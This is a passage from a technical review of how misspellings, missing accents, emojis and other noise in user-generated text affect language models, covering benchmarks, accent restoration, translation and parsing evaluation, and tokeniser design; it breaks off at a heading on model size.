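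The researchers tested three Qwen 3 models and three Gemma 3 models on 3,360 of the triplets. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the permitted answers, so a model could not lose points for answering in the wrong format. The table shows accuracy on the original questions and the loss in percentage points on the heavily edited ones. The last three columns are averages calculated from the published scores for each task.

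| Model | Original accuracy | Loss, all edits | Accents | Apostrophes | Typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 8 billion parameters | 73.96% | 1.79 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 4.0 |
| Qwen 3, 14 billion | 78.39% | 1.31 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion | 80.65% | 0.68 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 62.41% | 1.34 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 75.86% | 1.16 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 2.8 |
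| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 78.66% | 0.63 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

Over all three kinds of edit, the losses range from 0.63 to 1.79 points. For missing accents alone, they range from 0.1 to 0.9. Typos in the same share of words caused losses about four times as large on average, but the comparison is not exact because each kind of edit had its own set of questions.

The losses from missing accents are too small to rank the models. There were 1,120 test questions for accents, so a loss of 0.1 points is a net change of one answer, and a loss of 0.9 points is ten. Even with all the edits combined, the drop in accuracy was statistically significant only for the two smaller Qwen models. All six models lost a little accuracy from missing accents, but they answered the same questions, so this is weaker evidence that missing accents reduce accuracy than six separate experiments would be.

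Net losses also understate how many answers changed. On heavily edited questions of all kinds, the smallest Gemma model got 5.3% of the answers wrong that it had previously got right, and 4.0% right that it had previously got wrong. Depending on the model, between 63% and 94% of the newly wrong answers came from the quarter of questions on which the model had been least sure of a correct answer. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, for example, answered a lightly edited mathematics question correctly but got it wrong after a further edit to the accents.

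The models' probabilities also matched their accuracy less well. When the same Qwen model gave an answer a probability of 40 to 50%, it was right about 51% of the time on the original questions but only 34% of the time on the heavily edited ones. Yu and colleagues partly corrected the probabilities, without changing accuracy, by using a single adjustment fitted to clean questions.

The benchmark probably understates the harm that missing accents do, because its designers left out some of the worst cases. They never removed the accent from five common words that would turn into other words:

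| Protected word | Without the accent |
|---|---|
| à (to) | a (has) |
| où (where) | ou (or) |
| dès (from) | des (some) |
| sûr (sure) | sur (on) |
| dû (owed) | du (of the) |

Other collisions, such as "divisé" and "divise", could stay if reviewers judged that the answer was unchanged. The designers also protected the answer options in mathematics questions and the words whose meanings the models had to compare. These choices make sense for a test with fixed answers, since an ambiguous question has no fair answer key. But they mean the benchmark mainly measures splitting, in which a word has an unfamiliar but recognisable spelling, and includes much less merging.

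The other limit is that the benchmark changes only 10% of words, while somebody who never types accents changes every accented word. The Czech experiment was closer to that situation because it removed all accents. Its tasks were also harder, since the software had to produce the right words rather than choose among a few answers. The large Czech losses are therefore compatible with the small French ones. Nobody has shown with this benchmark that current models handle completely unaccented French equally well.

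### Restoring accents before processing

A developer can restore missing accents before the text reaches the model, instead of making the model handle unaccented text. The simplest method looks up each unaccented word in a list and replaces it with its most common accented form. It can't use context, so it always restores an ambiguous word the same way, and it can't restore words that aren't in the list.

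Ács and Halmi used letters instead. For each vowel that could have an accent, their program uses the four characters before and after it to decide which accent, if any, to add. It does this with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about those characters. Each of the five plain vowels has its own tree. There are two options for "a", "e" and "i", and four for "o" ("o", "ó", "ö" and "ő") and "u". The program needs only about 5 MB of memory, so it can run on a phone.

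Newer methods use more context. *Diacritics Restoration using BERT with Analysis on Czech language* (2021) tests a BERT-based system on 12 languages. Other researchers treat restoration as translation from unaccented to accented text, or ask a large language model to do it.

Researchers test these methods by removing the accents from a text and checking whether the system puts the same ones back. These are some of the results per word:

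| Language | System | Test text | Words correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian | Decision trees | Web pages | 98.4% |
| Hungarian | Decision trees | Facebook comments | 92.8% |
| Romanian | Neural network from 2019 | Mostly literature | 97% |
| Yorùbá | Yo-ByT5 | Sentences on many subjects | about 85% |
| Yorùbá | gpt-oss-120b | The same sentences | about 63% |

The baseline for these percentages is a program that leaves every word unchanged. It would get about 59% of the words right in Hungarian web text, where that many words have no accents, but only about 15% in the Yorùbá corpus. Yo-ByT5, a model that Gali and Muhammad trained to restore Yorùbá accents, therefore achieves a lot even though it gets one word in seven wrong.

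The Hungarian score on Facebook comments is too low because the answer key is what people typed. Ács and Halmi examined 200 cases in which the output differed from the original comment. In 17% of them, the writer had left out the accents and the program had correctly added them. In another 7.5%, the program had corrected a misspelled word, and in 3.5% both versions were acceptable. If those 200 cases are typical, 28% of the apparent errors are not errors, and the true score is about 95%. The BERT study notes a similar problem with edited text, where several accented versions of a sentence may be plausible but the test accepts only one.

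In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Diacritic Restoration in Romanian Texts*, Nadăs and Diosan (2025) asked language models to restore the accents in 2,000 short Romanian texts. They averaged eight measures based on letters and words to score the results. Copying the unaccented text scored 0.810, because most letters need no accent. GPT-4o scored 0.964, which closes about four fifths of the gap between copying and a perfect score. The 97% in the table comes from a study they cite and is not comparable with this average.

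About 21% of the errors in the analysis involved "â" and "î". The two letters stand for the same sound, and since a 1993 spelling reform the choice between them has depended mostly on their position in the word. These errors seldom change the meaning, and a simple program could correct many of them afterwards.

### When restoration makes things worse

Several models in the Romanian test scored below 0.810, the score for copying the input unchanged, so using them would have been worse than doing nothing. Llama 3 8B scored 0.766, and Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, scored 0.608. In the error analysis, Mixtral inserted about 16 accented letters per text, compared with about 6 for GPT-4o. Some of the low scores reflect trouble following the instructions rather than poor Romanian, but a developer who used the output would still get the wrong text. These models date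 from 2023 and 2024, and the test does not show how current models would do.

A restoration system can also damage words that were correct. The Hungarian program sometimes changed "ez" (this) to "éz", which is not a word, and the English word "storage" to "stóragé". Invented words made up almost 40% of its sampled differences on Facebook. The dictionary method avoids them, but its errors are harder to notice because they are real words, as when it turns "el" (away) into "él" (lives). A model that accounts for missing accents can still interpret "el" either way, but the wrongly restored "él" points to the wrong word.

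Whether restoration helps overall depends on how many accents were missing. Let p be the share of words with missing accents, r the share of those that the system repairs, and e the share of correct words that it damages. The change in the share of correct words is

p × r − (1 − p) × e

Suppose a system repairs 95% of the words that are missing accents and damages 2% of the others. If 40% of the words are missing accents, the system produces a net gain of about 37 correct words per 100. If only 1% are, it repairs about one word per 100 and damages two. A developer should therefore restore accents in messages that have none, but be more careful with messages that already have most of them.

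Large language models add another risk, because they may rewrite the text. Gali and Muhammad compared seven systems on 3,330 Yorùbá sentences and separated wrong accents from changes to the words themselves. Yo-ByT5 put wrong marks on 10.1% of accented letters, and mT5-base, an older model twice its size, did so on 10.3%. But replaced, added or dropped words made up only 0.84% of Yo-ByT5's errors, compared with 26% of mT5-base's.

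Gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, got the marks wrong on 28% of accented letters. It kept the underlying words intact in 53% of sentences shorter than 60 characters, but in only 3% of those with 240 characters or more. This matters because a missing word does more harm in a long message than a missing accent. Gali and Muhammad tried only one prompt and one run, so better instructions might help.

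In the French benchmark, Yu and colleagues used LanguageTool, a grammar checker, to repair all three kinds of edit. On the heavily edited questions, this raised accuracy by 0.2 to 0.9 points for every model. These gains were again net of new errors. For the smallest Qwen model, 83 wrong answers became right and 52 right ones became wrong. On the lightly edited questions, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model gained 40 correct answers and lost 45. LanguageTool did little harm to the original questions, where no model lost more than 10 correct answers out of 3,360.

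### Letters that look alike

Some apparent accent errors are differences in how computers store letters. Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, has separate numbers for "ș" with a comma below, which is correct in Romanian, and "ş" with a cedilla, which is correct in Turkish. They look almost the same, and older Romanian texts often contain the Turkish letter. A test that compares characters would mark "şi" as wrong if the answer key has "și" (and). The variants also make splitting worse, since the same word may appear as "și", "şi" and "si". Rotaru replaced the Turkish letters before training.

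Hungarian has a similar problem with "ő" and "ű". Two old encodings used the same numbers for different letters, so software that assumes the wrong encoding shows "õ" and "û" instead. Ács and Halmi note that people also type the wrong letters as substitutes.

In Yorùbá, the same visible letter can have several encodings, because Unicode allows a mark to be part of the letter or a separate character after it. Standard Unicode normalisation converts one form into the other, but it doesn't turn a cedilla into a comma, so developers have to add such replacements themselves. Gali and Muhammad found that 3.56% of the dots under letters in their Yorùbá test set used non-standard characters. They corrected these and converted the systems' output and the answer key to the same form before scoring. Otherwise, a system could have lost points for letters it had restored correctly.

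## The same text before and after correction

The best way to separate the effect of noise from the effects of topic and genre is to run a system on the same user-generated text twice, once as written and once after a person has corrected it. Evaluators score both outputs against the same reference answers, such as a single set of translations.

If researchers also have a score on news, they can split the total drop into two parts. With S for the system's score,

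S(news) − S(raw) = [S(news) − S(corrected)] + [S(corrected) − S(raw)]

A test across corpora measures the total drop in score from news to raw user text. The drop from news to corrected user text is the *genre part*, the loss that would remain if everybody online used standard spelling and grammar. It includes differences in topic. The further drop from corrected to raw text is the *noise part*. If a parser scores 90% on news, 80% on corrected forum posts and 76% on the raw posts, it loses 14 points in total, 10 to genre and 4 to noise.

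The genre part is harder to measure than the noise part because it requires subtracting scores from two different test sets. This is reasonable for accuracy or the labelled attachment score if both sets have the same labels, annotation rules and scoring program, but not for BLEU or COMET. A BLEU score depends on sentence length, how freely the translators worded the references and how many words are the same in both languages, so a system could translate two texts equally well but score 35 on one and 25 on the other.

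The boundary between noise and genre also depends on the editor. An editor who replaces "finna" with "going to" counts dialect as noise rather than genre.

### Translating user text and its correction

Náplava and colleagues built FAUST, a test set of 2,223 Czech sentences that people typed into the translation website reverso.net, each with a hand-corrected version and an English translation. Peters and Martins later wrote that they knew of no corpus with noisy text, corrections and translations, but FAUST has all three.

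Náplava and colleagues tested a Czech-to-English system they had trained on clean text, a version also trained on artificially damaged text, and the first system with an automatic grammar corrector in front of it.

| System | BLEU, raw | BLEU, corrected by hand | Noise part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean text | 43.3 | 50.9 | 7.6 |
| Trained on clean and damaged text | 47.0 | 50.5 | 3.5 |
| Automatic correction, then the first system | 44.1 | 50.4 | 6.3 |

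The clean-trained system scored 7.6 points lower on the noisy text than on the corrected text, a drop of about 15%. Training on damaged text recovered 3.7 of those points and lowered the score on corrected text by only 0.4. The automatic corrector recovered 0.8 points, about a tenth of the gain from human correction.

Rosales Núñez, Seddah and Wisniewski (2021), in *Understanding the Impact of UGC Specificities on Translation Quality*, made a similar comparison with 400 sentences from French social media. Normalising them raised the BLEU scores of three systems by 5.0 to 6.6 points. The best system, a Transformer (the design behind most current language models), rose from 28.6 to 33.6. This test is weaker than FAUST in that the researchers also normalised the English translations. The two scores therefore use different reference translations, and some of the gain may come from references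 that are easier to match. A single annotator made all the decisions, so there is no measure of how far a second would have agreed.

The French data do show which departures matter. The annotator had marked more than 1,310 of them separately, so the researchers could take a normalised sentence and put back just one. They then divided the BLEU score on such sentences by the score on the fully normalised versions. These are some of the ratios for the Transformer:

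| Departure put back | Share of BLEU kept |
|---|---|
| Phonetic spelling | 103% |
| Missing accents | 102% |
| Added or missing letters | 98% |
| Hashtags, mentions and links | 92% |
| Irregular capitals | 90% |
| Lengthened words or punctuation | 89% |
| Interjections | 86% |
| Emojis | 75% |

Misspellings barely affected the score, while emojis lowered it by a quarter. The researchers note that emojis are among the characters that may be missing from such systems' training data. The ratios above 100% indicate how imprecise the figures are, since misspelling a word is unlikely to help. Other systems had different weaknesses. Irregular capitals lowered an older design's BLEU score by a quarter.

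### How much of the drop on Reddit is spelling

MTNT, a set of Reddit comments with professional translations, has no corrected version of the comments, so it cannot show how much of the drop in score between news and Reddit comes from misspellings. Michel and Neubig trained an English-to-French system that scored 33.5 BLEU on news and 21.8 on the Reddit comments. Because they presented the data set as a test of robustness to noise, a reader could easily attribute the whole difference to misspellings.

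The COMET-slopes for swapped letters allow a rough check. With 2.18% of the English words misspelled, they predict losses of only 0.1 to 1.5 points. The table compares these predictions with the scores that Peters and Martins measured for English to French, on MTNT and on the clean test set to which they added errors.

| System | COMET, clean test set | COMET, MTNT | Difference | Predicted loss from spelling |
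|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 87.7 | 77.5 | 10.2 | 1.5 |
| NLLB | 88.1 | 79.2 | 8.9 | 0.5 |
| Tower | 88.8 | 80.7 | 8.1 | 0.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.8 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 0.1 |

The differences come from two test sets, so they are only approximate. But GPT-3.5 scored 7.5 points lower on Reddit, even though swapped letters hurt it only about a sixteenth as much as they hurt OPUS. It should have lost very little if misspellings caused most of the drop.

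The prediction leaves out other kinds of noise. Michel and Neubig also counted grammar errors, emojis and swear words, which together come to about 1.1 per 100 words. If each did as much harm as a pair of swapped letters, the predicted loss for OPUS would rise from 1.5 to 2.3 points. Nobody counted slang, dropped words or missing punctuation, so the true loss from noise is probably larger, though spelling alone explains little of the drop.

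Comparing the gap between systems on each test set avoids most of the problem with using different sets, since every system was tested on both. GPT-3.5 was 1.1 points ahead of OPUS on the clean set and 3.8 ahead on Reddit. By the estimate above, GPT-3.5's better handling of misspellings accounts for about half of the extra 2.7 points.

Some of the drop comes from the style of the system's output rather than from how well it handles the input. Michel and Neubig's system used the formal French "votre" (your) too often and the informal "tu" (you) and "ça" (that) too rarely. After brief extra training on other Reddit comments, its BLEU score rose from 21.8 to 29.7, closing two thirds of the gap to its news score. In their published French-to-English examples, very noisy sentences still came out badly.

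An automatic corrector cannot supply the missing clean version. Peters and Martins ran two correctors on the English comments, and both lowered the COMET score of all four systems by at least one point. With the larger corrector, Tower translated 29% of the comments better and 35% worse. Peters and Martins suggest that the comments contain too few errors for the corrections to outweigh the new mistakes a corrector makes.

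### Corrected tweets without reference translations

MultiLexNorm has the opposite problem. It pairs raw tweets with corrected ones but has no translations. Peters and Martins therefore had each system translate both versions and compared the results with CometKiwi, the quality-estimation version of COMET. If x is the corrected tweet, y(clean) the translation of the corrected tweet and y(noisy) the translation of the raw one, the loss is

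ΔQE = QE(x, y(clean)) − QE(x, y(noisy))

The scorer rates both translations against the corrected tweet, so the misspellings can affect the scores only by changing the translation. A ΔQE near zero means the system translated both versions about equally well.

| System | English to German | German to English | English to Spanish | Spanish to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 6.54 | 4.04 | 4.51 | 2.80 |
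| NLLB | 2.73 | 2.70 | 2.16 | 2.39 |
| Tower | 1.74 | 2.18 | 1.50 | 1.98 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.15 | 1.32 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

The systems rank in the same order in every column, and nearly the same order as with artificial errors, but the differences between them are much smaller. For English to German, swapped letters hurt OPUS 19 times as much as GPT-3.5, while real tweets hurt it less than six times as much. GPT-3.5 can undo swapped letters almost perfectly, but annotators also corrected abbreviations and slang in the tweets, and a system has to know what those mean to handle them. Tests with artificial typos may therefore exaggerate the advantage of stronger models on real text.

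Peters and Martins also used BLEU to compare the translation of each original tweet with the translation of its corrected version, which served as the reference. GPT-3.5 did not always score highest, as Tower was slightly ahead for English to German and NLLB for Spanish to English. But this comparison measures consistency rather than quality, since a system that mistranslates both versions in the same way gets a perfect score.

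### Parsing corrected tweets

Corrections cause an extra difficulty in parsing because they can change the number of words. Daiber and van der Goot's *The Denoised Web Treebank* describes a treebank in which one tweet reads "U da lil guy, ru?" and is corrected to "You are the little guy, are you?" The tweet has no word for the first "are", and "ru" stands for two words. The labelled attachment score requires the same words in the parser's output and the answer key, so it can't be used here.

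Daiber and van der Goot replaced it with an *aligned F1*, which works in four steps:

1. The treebank connects each corrected word to the word in the tweet that it came from. Words that the annotators inserted point to a special empty word.
2. The scoring program rewrites every grammatical relation in the answer key as a relation between the original words.
3. It does the same with the parser's output.
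4. It calculates precision and recall over these relations and combines them into F1.

If the correction doesn't add, remove, split or join any words, the result is the same as the labelled attachment score.

The treebank has 500 sentences from tweets posted on 7 January 2012. The researchers picked out the English tweets by hand, because language identification software tends to favour well-formed ones. They reported these results for a parser on half of the sentences:

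| What the parser received | Labelled F1 |
|---|---|
| Raw tweets | 60.2 |
| Tweets with rules for usernames, hashtags and links | 64.4 |
| The same, normalised automatically | 65.6 |
| The same, normalised by hand | 68.0 |
| Normalised by hand, with correct part-of-speech labels | 69.9 |

Hand normalisation added 3.6 points to the score reached with the rules, and automatic normalisation added 1.2, a third as much. Daiber and van der Goot nevertheless describe the automatic result as close to the upper bound set by hand normalisation.

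The rules for usernames, hashtags and links raised the score by 4.2 points, more than correcting every word did. These elements are part of how Twitter works, not mistakes. Noise therefore accounts for about 4 points if they count as features of the genre and about 8 if they count as noise.

Either way, genre probably matters more than misspellings. Even with hand-normalised words and correct labels, the parser scored only about 70, while Malt, the news-trained parser that Foster and colleagues tested in 2011, scored 88% on news. The 18-point gap is only a rough guide because the two figures come from different parsers and annotation rules, but it is too large for misspellings to be the main reason parsers of that period did badly on tweets.

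### Reddit posts at the 2025 translation contest

RoCS-MT is the largest recent comparison of this kind. Bawden and Sagot found candidate posts on Reddit with keyword searches and picked passages by hand. They included some writing by non-native speakers but avoided posts that mix languages. They also split the text into sentences by hand, which was difficult because many posts lacked standard punctuation and some had line breaks mid-sentence.

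They normalised as much as they could without making the text unnatural. For the second version, in 2025, they undid some corrections that had removed features of dialect. They also sorted the non-standard forms into finer categories, which separate "m8" for "mate" (a digit used for its sound) from "sesh" for "session" (a shortened word) and "furhter" for "further" (swapped letters). They have not yet reported scores for each category.

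Fifty-six systems translated the posts in 2025, most of them from English into twelve languages. The contest's organisers ran many of these themselves, including several well-known language models. Professional translations existed for only some of the languages, so Bawden and Sagot relied on two quality-estimation programs. One was CometKiwi, where higher scores are better. The other was MetricX, from Google, which estimates how bad a translation is, so lower scores are better. These are some results for Czech:

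| System | CometKiwi, normalised | CometKiwi, raw | MetricX, normalised | MetricX, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.8 | 73.2 | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| Claude 4 | 79.7 | 72.8 | 6.3 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.7 | 5.9 | 6.8 |
| NLLB | 77.2 | 68.9 | 7.9 | 10.1 |
| ONLINE-W | 79.1 | 68.9 | 6.6 | 10.0 |
| CUNI-DocTransformer | 76.3 | 58.6 | 8.2 | 13.6 |

All six systems scored lower on the raw posts with both programs. The three general language models lost about 7 points on CometKiwi, while CUNI-DocTransformer, from Charles University in Prague, lost almost 18. On normalised text it was only 3.5 points behind GPT-4.1, so a test on clean text would have revealed little about how badly it handles real posts.

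The companies behind these language models have since released stronger ones, so the scores describe 2025.

### What the scores reward

BLEU gives a system credit for copying links, usernames, emojis and many names, which are the same in the source and the translation. This weakness matters especially for social media. Rosales Núñez and colleagues measured it by scoring the untranslated French text against the English references. The French text got 2.7 BLEU on news and 15.1 on social media. One of their news-trained systems scored only 9.9 on the same social media posts, but 17.1 when they made it copy every unknown word.

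Copying mainly distorts the part of a score drop that comes from genre. A system may appear to handle social media almost as well as news because the posts contain so many easy matches. Copying has less effect on the part that comes from noise, since the raw and corrected versions of a post usually contain the same links and names.

Trained scorers have other problems. Bawden and Sagot ranked all the systems separately with CometKiwi and MetricX, counting how often each system was among the best 10% for a language. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked 38th with CometKiwi and 7th with MetricX, while GPT-4.1 ranked 17th and 6th. Bawden and Sagot suggest that the scorers may work poorly on non-standard text. They add that some developers had tuned their systems to do well on quality estimation, so those systems may rank higher than they deserve. The contest's organisers similarly warned in *Preliminary Ranking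 of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that automatic scores may favour systems that produce several translations and use quality estimation to choose among them.

In the published scores, two submissions, Kaze-MT and KYUoM, have identical results in eleven of the twelve languages on both programs. Two different systems would not translate a whole test set identically, so the output was probably blank or some other placeholder. A third submission, ctpc_nlp, has the same scores in every language except Czech. MetricX still ranked the three 9th, 10th and 11th, ahead of Claude 4, which was 24th. They ranked this high because of Maasai, an East African language that most systems translated badly, where their score of 9.7 was better than GPT-4.1's 15.0.

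These submissions also suggest how noise affects the scorer, CometKiwi, which gave them 4 to 5 points less on raw posts than on normalised ones. If the output was the same both times, only the English source can have caused the difference. A large part of the 7 points that the language models lost may then come from the scorer rather than from worse translations. The penalty could differ for real translations, so simply subtracting it would be wrong. Comparisons between systems are safer because all were scored on the same posts, and CUNI-DocTransformer still lost about 11 points more than GPT-4.1.

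Faulty output probably also explains the very large gap between raw and normalised text that Bawden and Sagot report for Icelandic and Maasai. They take it as a sign that models struggle more with noise in languages with little training data, but the largest gaps belong to a few submissions that all have the same two scores, 35.9 and 22.7, in these languages. GPT-4.1 lost 5.7 points in Icelandic and 2.4 in Maasai, less than in Czech.

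### Should the translation keep the writer's style?

Scoring can also penalise good translations. The professional translators of RoCS-MT worked from the normalised posts, so their translations don't reproduce lengthened words. A system that reproduces them matches the reference less well, even if it gives readers a better idea of how the writer sounded.

Quality estimation, which doesn't use reference translations, has the same bias. For the post saying politics used to be "moooorrreeee pollliitte", MetricX gave its best score, 4.6 (lower is better), to GemTrans. The GemTrans translation says in correct Czech that politics used to be much more civil and that a return to serious debate is needed, but it loses the emphasis. GPT-4.1's version, which kept the lengthened letters, scored 14.6, hardly better than the 15.3 for NLLB's partly English version. Bawden and Sagot concluded that both scoring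 programs may be unreliable for non-standard text.

They also marked how well each system kept the lengthening. In this one example, general language models tended to keep it, while dedicated translation systems more often wrote standard Czech or left words untranslated. If that pattern holds more widely, these scores penalize language models for doing something many users would want.

The measure Peters and Martins used for tweets has this bias too. It gives the scorer a clean source, but a translation that keeps the tone of a raw tweet may still score lower than a plain one, and the measure then counts the difference as damage from noise.

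### Errors in the answer key

Noise can also get into the answer key. Náplava and colleagues found that many words in a standard English test set for grammatical analysis were misspelled or wrongly capitalized, and that these errors had passed into the lemmas, the dictionary forms listed in the key. If the text has "recieved" and the key gives "recieve", software that copies the mistake scores higher than software that correctly answers "receive".

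They dealt with this by dropping every document in which a sentence began with a lower-case letter, which left more than half of the data. Only the lemma scores changed noticeably. This was sensible for an experiment that adds errors to clean text, but it would not work for a test of real noise, because it removes the documents that the test is about. Such a test needs someone to correct the answer key without changing the text.

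References can also be incomplete. In the first version of RoCS-MT, some translations, especially the Russian ones, left out emojis, so a system could lose points for keeping them. Bawden and Sagot restored the emojis in the second version. For some languages, they also added alternative translations where the English doesn't show the writer's gender but the translation must.

### Remedies and the 2026 contest

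A scorer should be given the corrected source even when the system translates the raw one, as in the comparison of tweets. *North Small Translate* (2026), which describes a translation model from Cohere, reports using a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to judge translations. For speech, the judge likewise received a transcript that people had cleaned up, so that recognition errors would not affect its scores. It scored accuracy and fluency separately, without reference translations. Cohere's researchers chose a language model as the judge because they had found that MetricX and a relative of COMET no longer agreed well with human ratings.

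Human ratings are the other remedy. WMT26 (2026) planned to have people compare the output of all systems in its contest, with fewer samples from the weaker ones. Each text came with instructions, and ignoring them counted as an error. The instructions could settle the question of style by specifying whether a translation should keep slang or lengthened words.

References have become less important in the contest. According to WMT26's task description, they exist for only some language pairs and consist of machine translations that people have edited or that software has selected. Such references may bias scores towards systems similar to the ones that produced them.

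The contest does not appear to have repeated the comparison of raw and normalised posts. RoCS-MT is not among the eight special test sets listed in the programme published by Machine Translate. The 2025 comparison uses only automatic scores, apart from Bawden and Sagot's own reading of a single post.

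## What makes some models more robust

OPUS and GPT-3.5 translate clean text about equally well, but misspellings hurt OPUS far more. The tokeniser, which splits words into pieces, is one possible cause, because a single wrong letter can change every piece of a word.

### How a misspelling changes the pieces

*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) shows how real tokenisers split "doctor" and the typo "doctro". One of them, from Google's ByT5 model, splits text into single bytes, which for plain English means single letters.

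| Tokeniser | doctor | doctro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | doctor | doct + ro |
| Llama 3.2 | doctor | do + ct + ro |
| mBERT | doctor | doc + tro |
| ByT5 | d + o + c + t + o + r | d + o + c + t + r + o |

GPT-4o's tokeniser has one piece for "doctor" but splits the typo "doctro" into "doct" and "ro", so the model has to recognise the word from those pieces and the rest of the sentence. Some misspellings can still cause errors when they leave the number of pieces unchanged. When Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in "The number of days in a week is", 6 of the 14 models they tested got the answer wrong.

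Keyboard errors roughly double a tokeniser's fertility, the average number of pieces per word. In *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, Peters and Martins measured a rise on English text from 1.25 to 2.71 for OPUS and from 1.24 to 2.23 for GPT-3.5. Even dropping a letter increases the number of pieces, although it shortens the text. The extra pieces slow translation.

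Fertility doesn't explain why some systems are more robust. NLLB's fertility rose the least of the four systems', from 1.40 to 2.20, yet its COMET-slope for keyboard errors in English-to-French translation was three times as steep as GPT-3.5's. In Korean, Tower cuts even clean text into more than six pieces per word, so a typo leaves many of them unchanged. With two letters swapped in every word, Tower's pieces matched the clean ones with an F1 of 50.0, compared with 27.6 for NLLB. Yet swapped letters degraded Tower's translations slightly more than NLLB's.

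Models can also read correctly spelled words when a program splits them into unusual pieces. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports that splitting Chinese text into single characters lowered the score of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct from 77.8 to 74.2 on exam questions and from 78.8 to 76.8 on mathematics. A Chinese character carries more meaning than a Latin letter, so this is an easier test than splitting "doctor" into six letters. Still, the result suggests that much of the harm from a typo comes from the wrong letters rather than the larger number of pieces.

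Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, counted how many tokens each kind of damage changes. Replacing one character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while deleting a word changed 1.0 to 1.7. They describe character noise as 4 to 10 times as disruptive, but that ratio compares damaging a given share of characters with deleting the same share of words. A text has several times as many characters as words, so the character noise involves many more edits. Per edit, their figures imply a ratio of about two or three. The number of changed tokens is also an incomplete measure of harm, because when both kinds of damage changed equally many tokens, deleting words altered the models' representation of a sentence about three times as much as character noise did.

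Some pieces cause extra trouble because they rarely appear in a model's training data. Byte-pair encoding, a common way to build a tokeniser, starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new piece. The intermediate pieces stay in the vocabulary even if they almost never appear outside a longer word. *LiteToken* (2026) gives the example of "asssembly", which can become "ass" and the rare piece "sembly". Misspellings chosen to produce such pieces lowered the scores of Qwen 3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters by 1.78% and 0.98%. Removing the intermediate pieces from the vocabulary reduced the losses to 0.82% and 0.29%. Rare pieces therefore do only slight harm, even in a test designed to trigger them.

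### Characters and bytes

A model that reads single characters should handle typos better than one that reads word pieces, because a typo changes only one or two of its inputs. Tao and colleagues tested this with four models that turn sentences into lists of numbers, with similar lists for sentences with similar meanings. They gave all four the same additional training and then replaced 10% of the characters at random, enough to damage about 40% of five-letter words. CANINE, which reads characters, kept 70% of its score on clean text for judging how similar two sentences are. The other three models, which read word pieces, kept between 49% and 55%. When the researchers deleted words instead, all four kept 85 to 90%. The models had different original training, which may explain part of the gap, but the similar results for deleted words suggest that the tokeniser matters.

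Altıntaş and colleagues controlled the comparison more tightly. They trained 14 models of about one billion parameters with the same design, the same starting values and the same sources of text, but with 14 different tokenisers. Native speakers then altered simple questions in ways that people really write. With A for accuracy, a model's loss is

(A(clean) − A(altered)) / A(clean)

These are some of the losses on English questions:

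| Tokeniser | Typos | Spelling errors | Lengthened words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5 | 17% | 6% | 11% |
| TokenMonster | 8% | 10% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 12% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 | 8% | 14% | 27% |
| Qwen 3 | 23% | 17% | 36% |
| Average of all 14 | 15% | 14% | 21% |

The rows are labelled by tokeniser, and the models tested are small ones, not GPT-4o or Qwen 3. ByT5's byte tokeniser did best of the 14 on spelling errors and second best on lengthened words, but slightly worse than average on typos. The test is too small to rank tokenisers by a single kind of error. Its 1,180 English examples cover 42 kinds of change, or about 28 each, so one answer moves a score by about four points.

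The model using TokenMonster, an unusual tokeniser with only 32,000 pieces, had the smallest average loss of accuracy across all languages and kinds of change, 17% compared with an average of 24% for the 14 models. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that splitting a word the same way wherever it appears helps. Many tokenisers have separate pieces for "hello" with and without a space before it, while TokenMonster treats them alike. But the TokenMonster model also had the lowest accuracy on clean questions, 76% compared with an average of 84%. After the average losses, its accuracy on altered questions was roughly 63%, no better than the average model's 64%.

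Reading bytes also takes more computation. ByT5 uses 4.40 pieces per English word, while the other 13 tokenisers use between 1.14 and 1.75. Newer designs reduce this computation by grouping bytes into larger units. *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) describes one that beat two Llama 3 models by more than 25 points on tasks such as manipulating the letters of a word, although it had a sixteenth as much training data as Llama 3.1. Those tasks test knowledge of spelling, which should help with misspelled text, but they do not test whether a model understands such text.

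An older character-based translator did worse than other models on user-generated text, which it should have handled well. Rosales Núñez, Wisniewski and Seddah (2021), in *Noisy UGC Translation at the Character Level*, trained char2char, which reads and writes single characters, on French and English subtitles. On French social media it scored 23.8 BLEU, compared with 27.5 for a Transformer that used word pieces. It did relatively well with missing accents and lengthened words, but it garbled names and rare symbols. It turned "flappy bird", the name of a game, into "flappe bird", though it copied "Flappy Bird" correctly. The reference translations contained 345 hash signs, while char2char produced 8 and the Transformer 105.

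To find the cause, the researchers trained char2char to copy random strings made from 164 characters. It scored 92.9 BLEU on new strings of the same characters but 54.5 on strings that also contained unfamiliar ones. An unknown character caused errors in the output well beyond its own position.

Char2char handled unfamiliar characters better with a shorter character list. The model replaces every character outside its list with one "unknown" symbol. If the list covers all the training text, that symbol never appears in training, so the model cannot learn to handle it. In the copying test, shortening the list from 164 characters to 125 and replacing the unknown symbols in the output with the original characters raised the score on unfamiliar characters to 96.6. In translation, cutting the list from 300 characters to 75 raised the score on one set of Reddit comments from 20.9 to 24.0, close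 to the Transformer's 25.0.

A byte model has no unknown symbols, since every emoji is a sequence of the same 256 bytes, but it can still interpret rare sequences poorly. When an emoji replaced a word in the TokSuite questions, the ByT5 model lost 32% of its accuracy, compared with an average of 24%. The model with Aya's tokeniser, which has a single piece for the Japanese flag, lost 11%.

### Size

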